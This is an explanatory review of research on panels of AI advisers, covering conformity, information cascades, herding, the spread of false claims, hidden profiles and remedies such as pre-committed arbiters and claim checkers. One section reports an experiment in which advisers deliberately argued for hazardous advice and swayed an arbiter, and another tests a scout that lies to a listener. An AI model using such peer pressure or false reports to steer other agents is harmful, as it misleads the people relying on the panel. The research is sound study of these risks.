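Current frontier models conform too, at least to plausible answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, every model tested moved readily to an answer close to its own, but hardly at all to a distant one. The paper concludes that a few peers could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. This is a worrying risk in long discussions, because each round offers another step.

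These rates give a rough idea of how much an adviser's agreement is worth as evidence after it has read its peers' answers. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions before reading those answers, and then changes its mind as often as the models did on MMLU. They abandoned right answers 22.8% of the time, and when their peers agreed on the right answer, they adopted it in 59.6% of the cases where they had first been wrong. The adviser then ends up agreeing with right peers 91.9% of the time and with wrong peers 38.2% of the time. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the peers are right by 2.4, compared with 4 if it had answered without reading theirs. The factor falls to about 1.5 with the GPQA rates and about 1.3 with the SimpleQA rates, so agreement is weaker evidence on the benchmarks where the models needed more help.

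Telling advisers to stand firm only partly helps. An adviser that never changed its answer would keep the full factor of 4 but learn nothing from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions meant to reduce conformity, and each one that protected right answers also made advisers reject more right corrections. The strongest preserved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of right corrections. The exception was asking the adviser to work through the question before committing to an answer. This improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where the adviser could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, but improved neither on questions of recall.

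### What one dissenter can do

People conform much less when they have a single ally. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites Asch's finding that one peer who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Language models respond less reliably to an ally. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, one dissenter who gave the right answer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer hardly helped, so the dissenter's answer mattered more than the break in unanimity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, most models conformed less when one of six peers dissented, but Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% in one set-up.

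Soffer and colleagues found that the effect of an ally depends on group labels. They gave 12 open models a wrong answer from a unanimous majority, with and without labels that sorted each model and its peers into groups. The groups were AI or human, one model family or another, or simply "Blue" and "Green". Without labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time.

| Majority that gives the wrong answer | No ally | Right ally from the adviser's own group | Right ally from the other group |
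|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When an adviser's own group was wrong, a right answer from an outsider made the adviser more likely to follow the group. This is a problem for mixed panels, where a model from another company may be the one that avoids a shared error. The models resisted outsiders most when the groups had meaningless colour labels, following the other group's wrong majority only 4.2% of the time. This wasn't good judgement, because they had no reason to think the other colour was less reliable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved conformity when the groups had no labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the labels' effect. Hiding the labels is a simpler precaution where the advisers don't need them.

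### Right minorities in medical panels

Experiments with scripted peers show what can change an adviser's answer, but not how often this happens in a working system. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which AI advisers play doctors, discuss a case and settle on an answer. The study, first released in October 2025 and since revised, covers 14,400 runs on six sets of medical exam, research and image questions, with models that include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

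GPT-5.2 first proposed labels for the failures in 720 records of discussions, and two clinical experts consolidated these into ten types. Two experts then coded 360 further records independently, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For the full set, Gemini 3 Flash read each discussion at fixed steps and judged whether each failure had occurred. When 400 of these judgements were checked against the majority view of three medical experts, Gemini had missed 6 failures and reported 48 that the experts rejected. It had flagged a failure in 200 of the 400, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong, and the rates below are probably somewhat too high.

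In 5.11% of cases, at least one adviser gave the right answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one question about an X-ray or scan, for example, a minority in the radiology role noticed enlarged ventricles in the brain, but the system sided with two advisers who called them normal. The percentage looks small because it is a share of all cases, including the many in which nobody dissented or the majority was right. A better measure would be how often the system rejected the minority's answer when the minority was right, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that.

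The rate at which discussion suppressed a correct minority rose from under 4% at the concluding steps of the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Several of the systems stop as soon as the advisers agree, so the later rounds contain the harder and more disputed cases. These cases would show higher rates even if another round did no harm, so the rise may not mean that longer discussion suppresses more correct minorities.

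Zhu and colleagues also found that advisers repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.42% of cases. A case counted if this happened even once, but the rate per individual check was still 86.89%. In 5.48% of cases, the system overlooked a contradiction in the reasoning. In one case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating model described this as a difference in terminology. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since at most one of the rules could be right. A doctor would notice this only by comparing the reasons as well as the answers.

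### Safe advisers and unsafe joint advice

Advisers that are each safe alone can give unsafe advice together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list conformity as one cause, because agents that reinforce one another's errors produce a false consensus. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *When Debate Amplifies Risk* with 100 cases they wrote, each pairing a question with several documents, some safe and some hazardous. When a model read all the documents by itself, it never recommended the hazardous option.

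They then had advisers discuss the same documents over three phases. Another copy of the model, the arbiter, read the documents and the transcript and gave the final advice. Mao and colleagues kept the documents fixed but varied how many advisers argued for the hazardous option and how those advisers presented themselves. The table shows how often the arbiter recommended that option, with DeepSeek's chat model in every role.

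| Condition | Three advisers | Five advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| One adviser argues for the hazard | 1% | 0% |
| Most advisers argue for the hazard | 68% | 100% |
| An adviser with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Its advocates sound certain while the others hedge | 33% | 100% |
| Both sides express measured confidence | 0% | 6% |

With five advisers, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also recommended the hazard in every case when most advisers argued for it, and Qwen-Plus did so in 77% of cases. This is a clear case of harmful consensus, because the models had rejected the same hazards on their own.

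The advocates argued for the hazardous advice because Mao and colleagues instructed them to, or gave them only the hazardous document. The experiment therefore shows what happens once an attack or a bad search result has slanted a panel, but not how often ordinary panels become slanted. The balanced discussions produced no unsafe advice. The result for confident advocates seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo, whose models trusted peers less when those peers claimed to be certain. This may be because Mao and colleagues also made the safe advisers hedge, so the arbiter was comparing confident advice with hedged advice.

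In their remedy, the arbiter first decides from the documents alone and records its decision. A program then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript. The arbiter may abandon its first decision only if the discussion contains verifiable evidence that it had not considered. This procedure reduced unsafe recommendations to 2% or less in all four models. The early decision accounted for most of the reduction, since removing it in a separate test raised the rate from 5% to 16%. Merely telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure made 81% of its answers unreadable when most advisers argued for the hazard.

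These cases were an easy test of the remedy in that the arbiter's first decision was always safe. Holding on to it could only help, and skipping the discussion would have worked just as well. The drug case is harder because an arbiter without D's laboratory result might start from "safe". It would then need to recognise the result as new evidence and reverse itself, and Mao and colleagues' cases do not test whether it would.

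## How does one error spread from adviser to adviser?

An error can spread even among advisers that weigh the evidence correctly. Suppose the advisers answer the drug question one after another, and each sees the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Each also has its own piece of evidence, such as a document that only it retrieved, which points to the right answer with probability 0.7. Before any evidence is seen, "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely.

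The first adviser follows its own evidence. The second gives the same answer if its evidence agrees. If its evidence conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and it flips a coin. Both are right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. Two matching answers are therefore right with odds of about 3 to 1. The third adviser's own evidence is right with odds of only 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the first two said "safe" and the third adviser's evidence points to "unsafe", its best choice is still "safe".

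The third adviser would have answered "safe" with either kind of evidence, so its answer gives the fourth no information. The fourth therefore faces the same odds as the third and makes the same choice, and so does every adviser after it. Economists call this an information cascade. The idea goes back to two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

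The first two answers match 79% of the time, and 24.7% of these matches are wrong (0.195/0.79). If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the next two advisers are in the same position as the first two were. About a quarter of all cascades therefore end in the wrong answer, however many advisers follow. The share falls to 15.5% if undecided advisers follow their own evidence instead of flipping a coin, because a wrong cascade then needs two pieces of misleading evidence. The table shows how often the majority is right when the same advisers answer separately and when they answer in sequence.

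| Advisers | Separately | In sequence, undecided advisers follow their own evidence | In sequence, undecided advisers flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 84.5% | 75.3% |

A cascade rests on very little evidence, so one adviser with better evidence should be able to break it. Suppose D's laboratory result gives odds of 9 to 1 for "unsafe", and D has heard "safe" three times. Together, the three answers give odds of only 3 to 1 for "safe", so D should dissent. But if D treats them as independent, it will calculate odds of 2.33³, or nearly 13 to 1, and answer "safe" too. Passing on the evidence itself would prevent the cascade, because the fifth adviser could then weigh all five pieces.

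### Do language models herd?

Language models are not ideal reasoners, so we can't predict from theory how strongly they follow one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 168,480 agents that recommended songs. Each agent ran on one of 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

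For each model, 1,440 agents made these choices independently. Under weak influence, agents in eight separate "worlds" of 720 each saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Under strong influence, agents in eight more worlds also saw the songs listed in order of popularity. The design copies Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues used its data as a human benchmark.

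The measure of herding was Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all songs of p log(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations in an influenced world and q is its share in the independent one. It is zero if the shares are the same. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

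The order in which agents happened to arrive had a lasting effect. The table shows how strongly a song's later popularity correlated with its popularity among the first 30 agents, and how strongly its overall popularity correlated with its independent appeal.

| | Weak influence: first 30 | Weak influence: independent appeal | Strong influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
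| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the worlds corrected themselves, by checking whether the later half of each world's recommendations was closer to the independent ranking than the earlier half. Among people, it was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it was sometimes closer and sometimes farther, and the change averaged close to zero under strong influence. The models might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

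More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation could be chance. But lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction. Comparing the models with people is less exact than comparing them with each other, because people listened to the songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

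No song choice is right or wrong, so these results can't show how often a panel of advisers would reach a false conclusion. Following the crowd may even be sensible for an agent recommending songs to others, since popularity is evidence of what others like. The experiment does show that models can turn an accidental early lead into a lasting one, and this could also happen with facts if each adviser sees a running count of earlier answers. But on a factual question, unlike a matter of taste, an adviser may find evidence that the leading answer is wrong.

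Each agent could read the lyrics of only four songs and could recommend only songs it had read. Popularity influenced which ones it read. Factual advisers that look up only the documents their predecessors cited would narrow their evidence in the same way. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell, but the main patterns remained.

### A model of one false claim

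Advisers usually exchange reasons as well as answers, and a false statement in those reasons can spread even when no one counts votes. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of an atomic falsehood, which is a single statement that contradicts the facts or the evidence an adviser was given. In the drug case, it might be A's claim that weak kidneys do not affect either drug. Another adviser adopts the claim by repeating it as true or by reaching a conclusion that depends on it.

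Let s be the probability that an adviser has adopted the claim. In each round, the adviser reads the messages of certain peers. Each peer that holds the claim passes it on with probability β, and an adviser that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. The probability for adviser i in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ))

where the product runs over the peers j that i reads. If β is 0.5, one peer that certainly holds the claim convinces a new reader half the time, two do so 75% of the time, and four do so 94% of the time. This assumes that each peer has an independent chance of succeeding. Copies of one model may instead tend to accept or reject a claim together.

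The claim's coverage is the average of s over all the advisers. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. They also show that, while few advisers hold an error, it grows only if β times ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the network's spectral radius, which measures how much the connections can multiply a message over many rounds. For five advisers, ρ is 4 if all of them read one another, 2 if four exchange messages only with a central one, and 0 in a one-way chain.

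To fit the model, Xie and colleagues tracked a meaningless codeword through groups of five agents for five rounds. It reached 98% coverage in the fully connected group, 100% in the star and 92% in the chain. The chain does not meet the growth condition, since β times 0 cannot exceed δ, but that condition describes the long run, and a message can travel down a chain long before the agents forget it. The codeword also contradicts nothing an agent knows, so these figures measure how text spreads rather than how readily advisers accept a false claim.

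A false claim reached every agent in five of six common multi-agent software frameworks, and 89% of agents in the sixth. Some of these set-ups included a reviewer, so assigning one adviser to check the others did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

How often advisers recover from errors seems to matter more than how often they make them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, all among open-weight models. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups. But 94% of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from an error, compared with 37% of the successful ones, and 71% contained premature agreement, compared with 20%. Some of the difference in recovery is true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. The order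 of the failures is more informative. After agreeing too early, advisers were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore the result of a tool, such as a search or a calculation, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that checks every message before the other agents receive it. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It either sends uncertain claims for a further check or passes them on with a warning, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be. The record also stores where each claim came from and which other claims it supports.

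This program kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs in its fastest mode and 94% in its strictest, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own message. A safe result took about 21,000 tokens in the fastest mode and 58,000 in the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues removed one part of the program at a time. When the program could detect false claims but not block or return them, only 3% of results were free of the error, compared with 2% without any protection.

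The program needs a reliable store of facts, which Xie and colleagues built for their own tasks. In the drug case, it could reject A's claim only if that store already contained D's laboratory result or correct information about the drug. Even if the program could not determine which adviser was right, its record of where claims originated could show the doctor that B and C had taken theirs from A, so all three votes for "safe" came from one source.

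### Chain, star or fully connected?

The drug example shows how the connections between advisers affect the spread of both errors and useful facts. Suppose A holds the false claim about the kidneys and D holds the laboratory result. In each round, every adviser reads the peers connected to it. Each peer that holds a claim passes it on with probability ½, and no adviser drops a claim. The example assumes that the two claims spread separately, although in practice an adviser would notice that they conflict. The table shows the average number of advisers that hold each claim after two rounds, including the one that started with it.

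| Arrangement | A's false claim | D's laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain from A to E | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Chain from E to A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Star with A in the centre | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Star with D in the centre | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Star with C in the centre | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In a chain, what each adviser can learn depends on the speaking order. If A speaks first, D's laboratory result can reach only E. Reversing the order lets D inform C, B and eventually A, while A's error reaches nobody. But to choose the order for this reason, a designer would already have to know which adviser to trust. The fully connected panel spreads the error and the laboratory result equally well, so its answer depends on which one the advisers keep when they notice the conflict.

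In a star arrangement, the panel depends heavily on the central adviser, which can also be a mediator. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks arranged this way. In both, an error that began in the centre reached every agent. An error that began at the edge reached only about 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other, because the central agent usually did not pass it on. A good central adviser can therefore protect the panel from other members' errors, though those members can do little about an error that starts in the centre.

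Han, Tan and colleagues found a similar dependence in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (January 2026). Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had labelled true or false. The central agent's answer was right 82% of the time when GPT-4o ran the centre and one branch and GPT-3.5 ran the other branch, and 77% of the time when the two models were swapped. The central agent also agreed more often with agents that ran the same model. Han and colleagues attribute this to a preference for familiar reasoning, but copies of one model would often agree even without reading one another's answers.

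They then compared a fully connected group with rings, in which each agent exchanged answers with its nearest neighbours. The figures are for their most accurate setting, which gave an agent's own answer three times the weight of a neighbour's.

| Model | Accuracy, two neighbours | Accuracy, six neighbours | Rounds to agreement, two neighbours | Rounds to agreement, six neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
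| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 78% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 85% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 83% | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The denser groups agreed sooner and were more accurate on average. But Han and colleagues also found that agents held more wrong answers with high confidence when they had many connections and gave little weight to their own judgment. For a doctor who relies on the panel's confidence to decide what to double-check, these errors could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

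The differences in accuracy are uncertain, since the standard errors may be as high as nine points. The results may not carry over to advisers that revise their answers freely, because the models are old and a formula computed each agent's new position from the stated answers and confidence scores.

### When some advisers have read something false

A and its peers might all be honest and still have read an outdated drug label. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, June 2026) studied panels in which some advisers had read a false passage relevant to the question. Each panel consisted of three copies of one model (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B), and the questions covered common sense, moral judgment and facts. The study paired each discussion with a vote among three separate answers, with the same number of advisers misinformed.

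With one misinformed adviser, discussion was never clearly better than a vote among separate answers. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models, because peers that would otherwise have outvoted the misinformed adviser switched to its answer. With two or three misinformed advisers, discussion followed by a vote beat separate voting by up to 24 points with GLM and GPT-OSS. Llama's gains were less consistent, and on common-sense questions it did worse with discussion than with separate voting. The drug case resembles a misinformed majority, so discussion can help more there than on a question that most of the panel already has right.

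The best way to end the discussion also depended on how many advisers were misinformed. "Consensus" in this experiment meant the last speaker's final answer. With one misinformed adviser in three, a final vote was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on moral questions, and on common-sense questions with GPT-OSS. With all three misinformed, consensus was about as accurate as the vote or up to 9 points better, perhaps because the last speaker had read the whole exchange and could weigh it.

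Larger panels did not follow this pattern. When five advisers discussed common-sense questions, consensus was at least as accurate as voting in all but two of the combinations tested, even when only a minority was misinformed. With GLM, much of consensus's advantage came from unreadable answers, which counted as lost votes. It is safest not to let the last speaker decide when that speaker may be misinformed. In three-adviser panels, the others adopted the misinformed adviser's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

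Advisers misinformed by the false passages had more influence because they disagreed more often, which gave the others more chances to switch. An uninformed adviser was no more likely to switch when it disagreed with a misinformed adviser than when it disagreed with another uninformed one.

True information could spread too. On the common-sense questions, giving one adviser a passage that supported the right answer produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. One misinformed adviser caused only 25% to 28% of the loss that three caused. On factual questions the difference was smaller, and with GLM there was none. This is encouraging for D, though a passage that supports the right answer may be easier to recognise as relevant than a laboratory result.

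Discussion did not fully correct the error when all three advisers had read the false passage. The panel's accuracy was still 16 to 45 points below that of a single adviser who had not read it. These losses probably overstate the usual danger because, for the discussions, Becker and colleagues chose passages that two other models had judged misleading. On moral and common-sense questions, those passages did three to seven times as much damage to single advisers as the other passages did.

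A one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy when all three advisers were misinformed. The gain was up to 18 points when the discussion ended in a vote and up to 28 points when it ended in consensus. When the advisers had true information or none, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, all of which could be due to chance. Adding a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. The advisers had already stated their answers by then, so a check has to come early enough to influence them.

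### Small differences that grow

A panel can also reach different decisions because of a change that should not matter. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (March 2026), Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy questions, each with three options, for 20 rounds. In one part of the study, they removed all randomness from the software, so that repeating a discussion with identical text gave the same result.

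They then wrote 20 versions of each question, all with the same facts and options. One was the original, ten were reworded, and nine changed only the formatting. The committees' preferences still moved apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. Small changes in wording usually affected the decision less when the agents judged the question once, without discussion. Discussion therefore tended to amplify the instability, though it was not the only source.

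On commercial services, committees gave varying results even with identical text and the randomness setting at zero. Shimao and colleagues measured how quickly repeated discussions of one question diverged. If the rates they measured held from round 3 to round 20, the distance between two discussions would increase by about half in a committee of identical models without roles, about fivefold in a committee of different models without roles, and about two and a half times in either kind of committee with roles. So mixing models, which can reduce shared errors, may also make a discussion less predictable.

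A stable committee can give the same wrong answer every time, and a committee that changes its answer to a close policy question may be facing a question with no right answer. But if five advisers call the drugs "safe" after one wording of the question and "unsafe" after another, the doctor should not rely on either discussion alone. Repeating the discussion with a few rewordings of the question that don't change its meaning would reveal the problem, though it takes several more discussions. Shortening the advisers' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 also slowed the growth of differences in all four scenarios tested, but a short memory could drop D's laboratory result.

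## When do advisers need to exchange what they know?

Voting can use only the information that advisers include in their votes. If each adviser holds a fact that is too weak on its own to change that adviser's answer, every vote can be wrong even though the facts together would have settled the question. This is the strongest argument for letting advisers communicate.

Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, and the drug combination is actually unsafe. We can again add up evidence in log-odds (natural logarithms), with positive numbers favouring "unsafe". Four advisers have read the same documents, which wrongly favour "safe" and are worth −2. Each adviser also has a private fact worth +1. Each adviser's total is therefore −1, a probability of 27% for "unsafe", so all four vote "safe". If they pooled their evidence, counting the shared documents once, the total would be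 −2 + 4 = +2, a probability of 88%.

| Method | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds | −4 / 4 | −1 | 27% |
| Multiplied odds | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 | −4 | 2% |
| Multiplied odds, shared evidence counted once | −4 − 3 × (−2) | +2 | 88% |

Multiplying the odds makes the panel more confident in the wrong answer because it counts the shared documents four times. Subtracting them three times leaves one copy. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the rule for n advisers:

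panel's log-odds = sum of the advisers' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone

This formula is the base-rate correction for multiplied odds, with the evidence that all the advisers share in place of the base rate. So advisers don't always have to talk, even when they know different things. But somebody has to know which evidence they share and how strong it is, perhaps by asking one more adviser that has read only the shared documents. With a panel of four, the formula triples any error in that estimate. If the extra adviser put the documents at −1 instead of −2, the formula would return −4 + 3 = −1, and the panel would be wrong again.

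The private facts must also be independent of one another, given the right answer and the shared evidence. Chu and Shen created these conditions with three advisers that each read a different sensor on a machine and all saw the same inspection. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, reported their probabilities so exactly that the formula gave the right joint probability for all 32 combinations of readings. Advisers that have each searched the web will rarely meet these conditions, since nobody knows how much of what they read overlaps.

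### Facts that matter only together

Advisers need to exchange what they know when their facts are informative only in combination, because no formula for combining their estimates helps then. In an example from Chu and Shen, one adviser knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each adviser puts the chance of a match at 50% whichever type it knows about, so their estimates don't show whether the connectors match. Exchanging the connector types settles the question. In a larger version that also involved capacity and temperature, the corrected formula was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

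The drug case could easily take this form. If D knew only that the patient's kidneys are weak, and A knew only that the kidneys remove one of the drugs, neither would have much reason to answer "unsafe".

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the shared facts favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied such tasks in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, using groups that chose a candidate in a simulated political caucus. In a simple version, all three members know the same three points for candidate B. Each also knows two points for candidate A, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else does. Every member prefers B by three points to two, although together they know four points for A. When all members had all the information, groups chose the better candidate 83%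 of the time. Stasser and Titus argued that when the information was divided, discussion tended to focus on what everybody already knew and on what supported members' existing preferences.

In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three people talked more about shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Selfish motives don't explain why groups choose poorly, since groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* still mostly chose the inferior option when the experimenters paid everyone to pursue the same goal.

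In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for language models. They designed three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time before any discussion when the agents had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and its own.

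In one of the hand-designed tasks, four village leaders choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. The facts they share make West City and East Town look attractive. One leader knows that the water is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release more. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts show that only North Hill is safe to reach. Neither fact about the truck rules out the tunnel by itself, so if the leaders exchanged only probabilities, they would leave out much of what they know.

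The table shows the share of participants who chose the right option.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

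Discussion helped nearly every model when the facts were divided among advisers. It helps much less consistently when all advisers hold the same information. But for GPT-4.1, discussion closed only 31% of the performance gap between advisers who each hold some of the facts and advisers who hold all of them. It closed 54% of the gap for people and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models. These figures don't measure how well panels do on ordinary questions, because Li, Naito and Shirado kept only tasks that advisers fail when they answer separately.

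### Why the facts stay hidden

The advisers mostly failed to state their facts, but they had little trouble using the ones they received. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 17.3%. When the program added everything an agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6% and 98.2%. Instructions helped less than adding the facts automatically. On the three tasks in the table's lower rows, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, and telling them only that others might know different things raised it to 36.7%.

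Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20, though that drop could be chance. Larger groups did worse. Groups of three scored 51.4% and groups of seven scored 2.3%, though on different sets of tasks. We should expect some decline, because each member holds a fact the group needs. If each fact has an independent 80% chance of coming up, all three come up 51% of the time and all seven 21% of the time.

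People seem to be better than models at this first step. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and model groups on a logic task and found that people almost always mentioned an answer that only one member had considered, usually early on, while model groups often never mentioned it. Newer models can have the same weakness. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026, with reasoning mode off. Groups voted for the right answer in 24.6% of discussions, while the same model was right 89.7% of the time when given every fact. Agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, though this count misses paraphrases.

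A simple schedule recovers most of the loss. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent spend two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7%, without telling the agents that their information differed. Babu and colleagues also designed their mediator for hidden profiles, but this schedule doesn't need one.

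### Trusting a lone fact and doubting a false one

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a hidden-profile experiment with more recent models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting would give the right option at least three of the four votes 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as badly as chance or worse.

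Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 older models and found no reliable link between performance and either size or individual accuracy. Groups of agents running Mythos 5, a strong model, largely overcame the problem but still scored roughly 15 points below a single agent with all the facts.

To solve a hidden profile, an agent has to recognise that its own fact matters, and the others have to believe it against an apparent consensus. The same publication also tests the opposite skill, rejecting false reports. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts report. As the rate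 of lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Making an adviser trust its peers more would help with hidden profiles but also make the adviser easier to deceive, and making it trust them less would do the reverse. Suppose A's own evidence gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for "safe". D reports a laboratory finding that occurs in 74% of unsafe cases and 10% of safe ones, which gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "unsafe". If D is always honest, the combined odds are 2.7 to 1 for "unsafe", and A should switch. If D invents such a finding in one case out of five, whatever the truth, the report gives odds of only 2.8 to 1, and A should be almost undecided. If D invents findings more often than that, A should keep its answer. D's message is the same in all three cases, so an adviser that gives every peer the same weight must sometimes reach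 the wrong conclusion.

The adviser needs information about this particular source or claim. In the scout test, that information comes from the overlap between reports. A hidden profile has no such overlap, because no other adviser can confirm or contradict a fact that only one adviser holds. D should therefore attach the laboratory report itself, so the others can check the finding without trusting D.

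Imel and colleagues tested a rule that favors rare facts. They wrote 60 decision tasks and varied which facts all four agents held and which only one held, without changing the text. A program then shortened the agents' discussion for a final decision-maker. In one version, it kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated.

| Facts that support the right option | Misleading facts | Accuracy when the program keeps the rarest facts |
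|---|---|---|
| Held by one agent | Held by all | 90% to 97% |
| Held by all | Held by one agent | 18% to 40% |

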